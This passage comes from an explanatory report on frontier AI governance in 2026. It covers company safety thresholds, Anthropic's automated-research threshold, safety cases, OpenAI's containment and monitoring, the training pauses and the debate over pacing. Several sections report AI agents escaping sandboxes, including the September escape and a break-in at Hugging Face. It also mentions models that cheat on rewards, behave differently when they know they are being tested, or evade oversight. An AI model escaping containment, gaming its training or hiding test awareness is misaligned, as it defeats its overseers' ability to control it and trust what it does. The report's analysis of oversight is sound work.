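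MAIM also conflicts with weight security. A company at SL5 would be very hard to steal from, but also hard for a rival to watch or sabotage, so the rival might feel it had to strike earlier or more openly. A company at SL3 is easier to watch, but a state that can get inside may prefer stealing the model to destroying it.

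## Set conditions for continuing, slowing or stopping

AI companies and governments have to act before they know when general AI will arrive or whether their safeguards will hold. They can combine a forecast with the evidence on security by comparing the date a dangerous capability might arrive with the date its safeguards should be ready. Suppose a company needs until the end of 2028 to protect its models from the most capable states. Giving equal weight to Scott Alexander's forecast and the LEAP panel's puts the median date for AGI at 2044, but still leaves a 16% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2028, before the protection is ready. A distant median date is therefore a poor reason to postpone the work.

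How much risk to accept depends on what people stand to lose. Sarma and colleagues note that two decision-makers can agree on a forecast and still choose differently, because their values and options differ. They advise governments to plan for early AGI as they plan for a conflict over Taiwan, without first settling how likely it is. For a company, planning includes deciding in advance what evidence would make it slow down or stop, because once a model is nearly ready to sell, the company has strong reasons to interpret the evidence in favor of continuing.

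### How company thresholds bind

According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a company's policy usually states when it will test its models and on what conditions it will halt development or deployment. The company can also revise the policy later, which makes its promises weaker than they look.

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without the warning-sign tests it had promised for the fourth. Anthropic answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did define capability thresholds for the fourth level.

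Version 3.0 of the policy, in force since February 24, 2026, made a larger change. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic reasons that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a careless one. But this condition removes the pledge when competitors are close, which is also when the pressure to cut corners is greatest. Leading US companies are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, so the condition would seldom be met.

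OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has affected research as well as releases. In August, OpenAI imposed its strictest controls although it had only preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that many Astra workloads stayed paused until OpenAI had moved them to safer environments, and that the new monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. OpenAI still decides for itself whether a model has reached a threshold.

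### Whether Anthropic has crossed its research threshold

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. An early version, from March 2025, covered a model that could fully automate the job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher or cause too much acceleration, according to NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models*. One of the two ways to meet the current version, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost. Anthropic says its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, doesn't seem close to doing this.

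The other is a doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic compares its current pace with both the fastest it has sustained without much help from AI and the pace it would expect now without that help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce further acceleration.

METR's estimates come close to meeting this test but don't clearly meet it. On these estimates, Anthropic's pace rose to 1.9 times its earlier level, and AI accounted for 80% of the rise. Without AI's share, the pace would have been 1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 1.18 times the earlier level. If the earlier pace was the fastest Anthropic had sustained without AI, the faster pace was 1.9 times that previous best and 1.9 / 1.18, or 1.6, times what it would have been without AI. At the upper end of METR's interval, these ratios are 2.8 and 2.1, which would pass.

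People who have studied the question disagree about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had done so by July 15, though it agreed that the models of that date posed little risk of catastrophe. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not yet" for that date. Ajeya Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, read METR's report on acceleration and Anthropic's policy and thought the company had already crossed the threshold.

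On November 2, Anthropic told US financial regulators that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 that it had met it. It based this on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress. The policy sensibly allows this, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic admitted in the same filings that it had recognized a past acceleration only afterwards. But METR says the redactions covered forecasts for future models, so outsiders can't check the expectations behind the decision.

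Anthropic's policy does not require it to stop when the threshold is crossed. The policy calls for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company records critical development work and uses AI to look for suspicious behaviour by staff and AI systems. Anthropic also plans deeper alignment tests and stronger attacks on its own safeguards. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it can't commit to following them alone.

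### What a safety case has to show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the method to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that AI developers should also be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. This shifts the burden of proof to the developer, which must stop if it lacks evidence of safety. Under a capability threshold, it could continue until tests showed danger.

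Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) comes close to this form. Its argument about misaligned models has eight main claims. One is that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe, pervasive and undiscovered misalignment. Another is that, if they do, other safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose those phrases mean 5% and 60%. The chance that such misalignment exists and the safeguards fail is then 0.05 × 0.4, or 2%. If the 5% should have been 20%, the result is 8%. The overall risk estimate therefore depends mainly on the first claim, and Anthropic concedes that test awareness may be more common than it believes and that dangerous tendencies might change suddenly in larger models.

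Independent review can find faults in such an argument even when its conclusion is right. In May, METR agreed that the risk from automated research with Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. The company had not considered that AI might greatly speed up research before automating it fully, and had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion largely because of evidence that appeared after the model's release.

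OpenAI published its own outline at the end of September 2026. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* divides the outline into alignment training, containment and monitoring. The next table compares each part with the evidence available now.

| Part | What OpenAI proposes | Evidence for it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment training | Remove training tasks that reward cheating; set limits on test awareness; keep the model's reasoning hidden from automated graders | Astra overstepped less often than Sol in most tests | Evidence that improvement carries over to the next model: GPT-6.1 Astra got worse |
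| Containment | Use partly trained frontier models to attack the sandboxes and every service they can reach | OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access | A measured escape rate: an agent got out in September, after OpenAI had tightened its controls |
| Monitoring | Watch agents live, pause dangerous runs automatically, and store records where nobody can alter them | Monitors caught the September escape within 15 minutes | The share of misbehaviour that monitors miss, especially when models write less reasoning |

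The best evidence is for monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI ran the records of the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI built the system after studying that incident, so the replay was an easy test. The September escape is more convincing because it was new to the system. A person began reviewing that alarm three minutes after it went off, and OpenAI has since built a control that stops a model's further output within 35 seconds of an order. In the summer, OpenAI had taken 55 days to trace its first warning to the cause.

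Alignment has the weakest evidence, for the reasons given in the section on testing. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The September outline also covers only reinforcement learning, so it leaves out theft and misuse after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, extends the approach. A model now has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release.

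### Triggers, and the time a review takes

A company can also agree in advance on triggers, which are observations that will force a new decision. Sarma and colleagues suggest two: AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks, and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happens, plans that assume a long wait for AGI need revision.

Public evidence doesn't show that either has happened, but both may be close. Astra's time horizon was reportedly about one working week. The share of research that Claude leads at Anthropic rose from almost nothing to about a quarter in the six months to August 2026. At the same pace, it would reach about half in February 2027. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolates the same data and expects Claude to be leading the company's research by mid-2027. But "leads under human supervision" may not mean the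 same as "substantially automates", so whoever adopts this trigger should define it first, and will also depend on the companies for the data.

A trigger must leave enough time for the response. METR's study of Anthropic took about 11 weeks, according to ETV Bharat. If progress was twice as fast as before, the company moved forward during the study by as much as it used to in

11 × 2 = 22 weeks

METR would have had to finish its review in five and a half weeks to allow no more progress in the meantime than 11 weeks used to bring. The whole process took even longer, at 16 weeks. METR's review of the August risk report covered models that existed on July 15, and it was published on November 5. By then Anthropic had finished training two more models.

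If a review takes 11 weeks and new safeguards take another four, the company has to start the review 15 weeks before it expects to reach the threshold, regardless of current test results. Evaluators who work permanently inside the company can shorten the review because they don't have to negotiate access and learn its systems each time.

A waiting period would allow time for review. Dario Amodei has proposed a law under which companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic will begin with 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. An 11-week review (77 days) would fit within a 90-day wait, but not within 60 or 14 days.

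The same figures show how much a wait could slow a runaway loop. In the example in the section on AI research, a company made six years of progress in three steps that took ten and a half months in total. If each step needed a new model, three 14-day waits would stretch this to about a year, and three 90-day waits to about 19 months. The real delay would be smaller, because researchers could keep using the older model during each wait. Olle Häggström, a critic of the AI race, writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he finds 14 days so inadequate that he is almost speechless.

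### What the 2026 pauses stopped

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused only part of their work in 2026, though headlines often described this as a halt to AI development.

| Company | What stopped | How long | What continued or resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July incident | Model use in research clusters with code execution or internet-capable tools | Depended on the workload | Work resumed case by case under tighter limits |
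| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment | Two weeks | Training resumed with wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Smaller runs continued |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days | GPT-6.2 Astra was on sale by mid-November |
| Anthropic, November | The first stage of training for its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Smaller-scale research continued |
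| Anthropic, November | General release of some new frontier models | Until it can better detect and prevent misuse | Existing models stayed on sale |

Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that OpenAI moved resources to safety during its August pause. Anthropic also moved resources to safety in the autumn. According to Mathur, Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved, and has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. A pause is more useful if it leads to work like this, because delay alone doesn't make models safer.

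The pauses were short relative to the pace of recent progress. If time horizons double every four months, an 11-day pause is about a tenth of the doubling time and a six-week pause about a third. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* notes that Anthropic may extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that outsiders can learn much from Anthropic's delay, because nobody outside the company saw the original training date and Anthropic alone decides when its safeguards are good enough. The company had already disclosed the delay to investors in October, and it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. The article accepts that there probably was some delay, since a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. The article is right that only someone with access to the training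 schedule could confirm the dates.

### The case for pacing and the objections

Amodei argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that better safeguards are no longer enough and that companies must improve capabilities more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. He was convinced partly by how quickly AI had advanced since the summer. At the end of September, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and elsewhere warned that AI might soon automate its own development. According to Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, they asked governments to find out quickly what was happening inside the companies.

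The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed Amodei's call, while Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it. The most common objection is that competitors will carry on, which Amodei accepts as a reason not to stop altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls a full pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He thinks the US has room to slow down, since its models are generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up between an eighth and a quarter of that lead, and repeated delays would use up more unless China slowed down too. He therefore also wants talks with China and continued limits on chip exports.

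Delay also postpones benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If advanced AI would save a million lives a year, postponing it by six weeks would lead to about 115,000 deaths that it could have prevented. But if a catastrophe would kill a billion people, the delay would still save more lives on average than it lost if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by more than about 0.012 percentage points. Since that is a very small reduction, this argument against delay is weak if the delay improves safety. It is much stronger if the delay only lets a less careful company take the lead, because the risk might then rise.

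Others think the danger is overstated. Tech Trenches says the industry has repeated such warnings since 2019 and points out that Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced the delay. Companies do gain from describing their products as powerful. But Hugging Face and the Australian government suffered break-ins, and METR, which takes no payment from Anthropic, found more acceleration than it had expected. This evidence doesn't prove that a catastrophe is likely, but it is hard to dismiss as marketing.

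Some critics want Amodei to go much further. Häggström compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop the car. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, signed a statement against Anthropic's risk-taking just before its share listing. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter, led the statement. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz asks Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country joined. Amodei has promised to stop if he comes to believe that AI can't be built safely. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover this, so the promise doesn't specify what would lead him to stop.

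### Who can enforce a limit

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, and it can fine companies or restrict a model's sale. In the United States, California requires transparency from frontier developers, and Illinois has passed an audit requirement. Six technology companies signed a White House accord in September that supports outside evaluation but is voluntary.

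Much of the risk arises before release, when the law covers less. An internal research model did most of the hacking in July. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the company's procedures under Californian and European law to released models, and covers internal models only in some cases, where the risk is that a model might evade human oversight.

Amodei wants a federal law to fill this gap. Public agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block internal training as well as release. States could pass stricter rules, and companies that obeyed the law would still be liable for harm they caused through carelessness. Mowshowitz supports these ideas but doubts that risk reports and audits would restrain a company that wanted to evade them. He also says companies have not given embedded evaluators the full employee-like access they promised.

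OpenAI would rather begin with agreed standards. In an essay published on November 30, it proposed limiting how far AI may exceed human intelligence and requiring proof of adequate safeguards before each new level (The Free Press Journal, *ChatGPT Turns 4*). According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, OpenAI doesn't specify in the essay where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

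OpenAI suggests measuring the levels partly by perplexity, which is how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models score lower. Developers can measure perplexity early in training, before a model has learned to act as an agent. But it doesn't capture gains from reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also concedes that it is hard to compare between companies, and outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its private code.

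Mowshowitz says Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. Anthropic thinks AI might start to replace large research teams at about that time.
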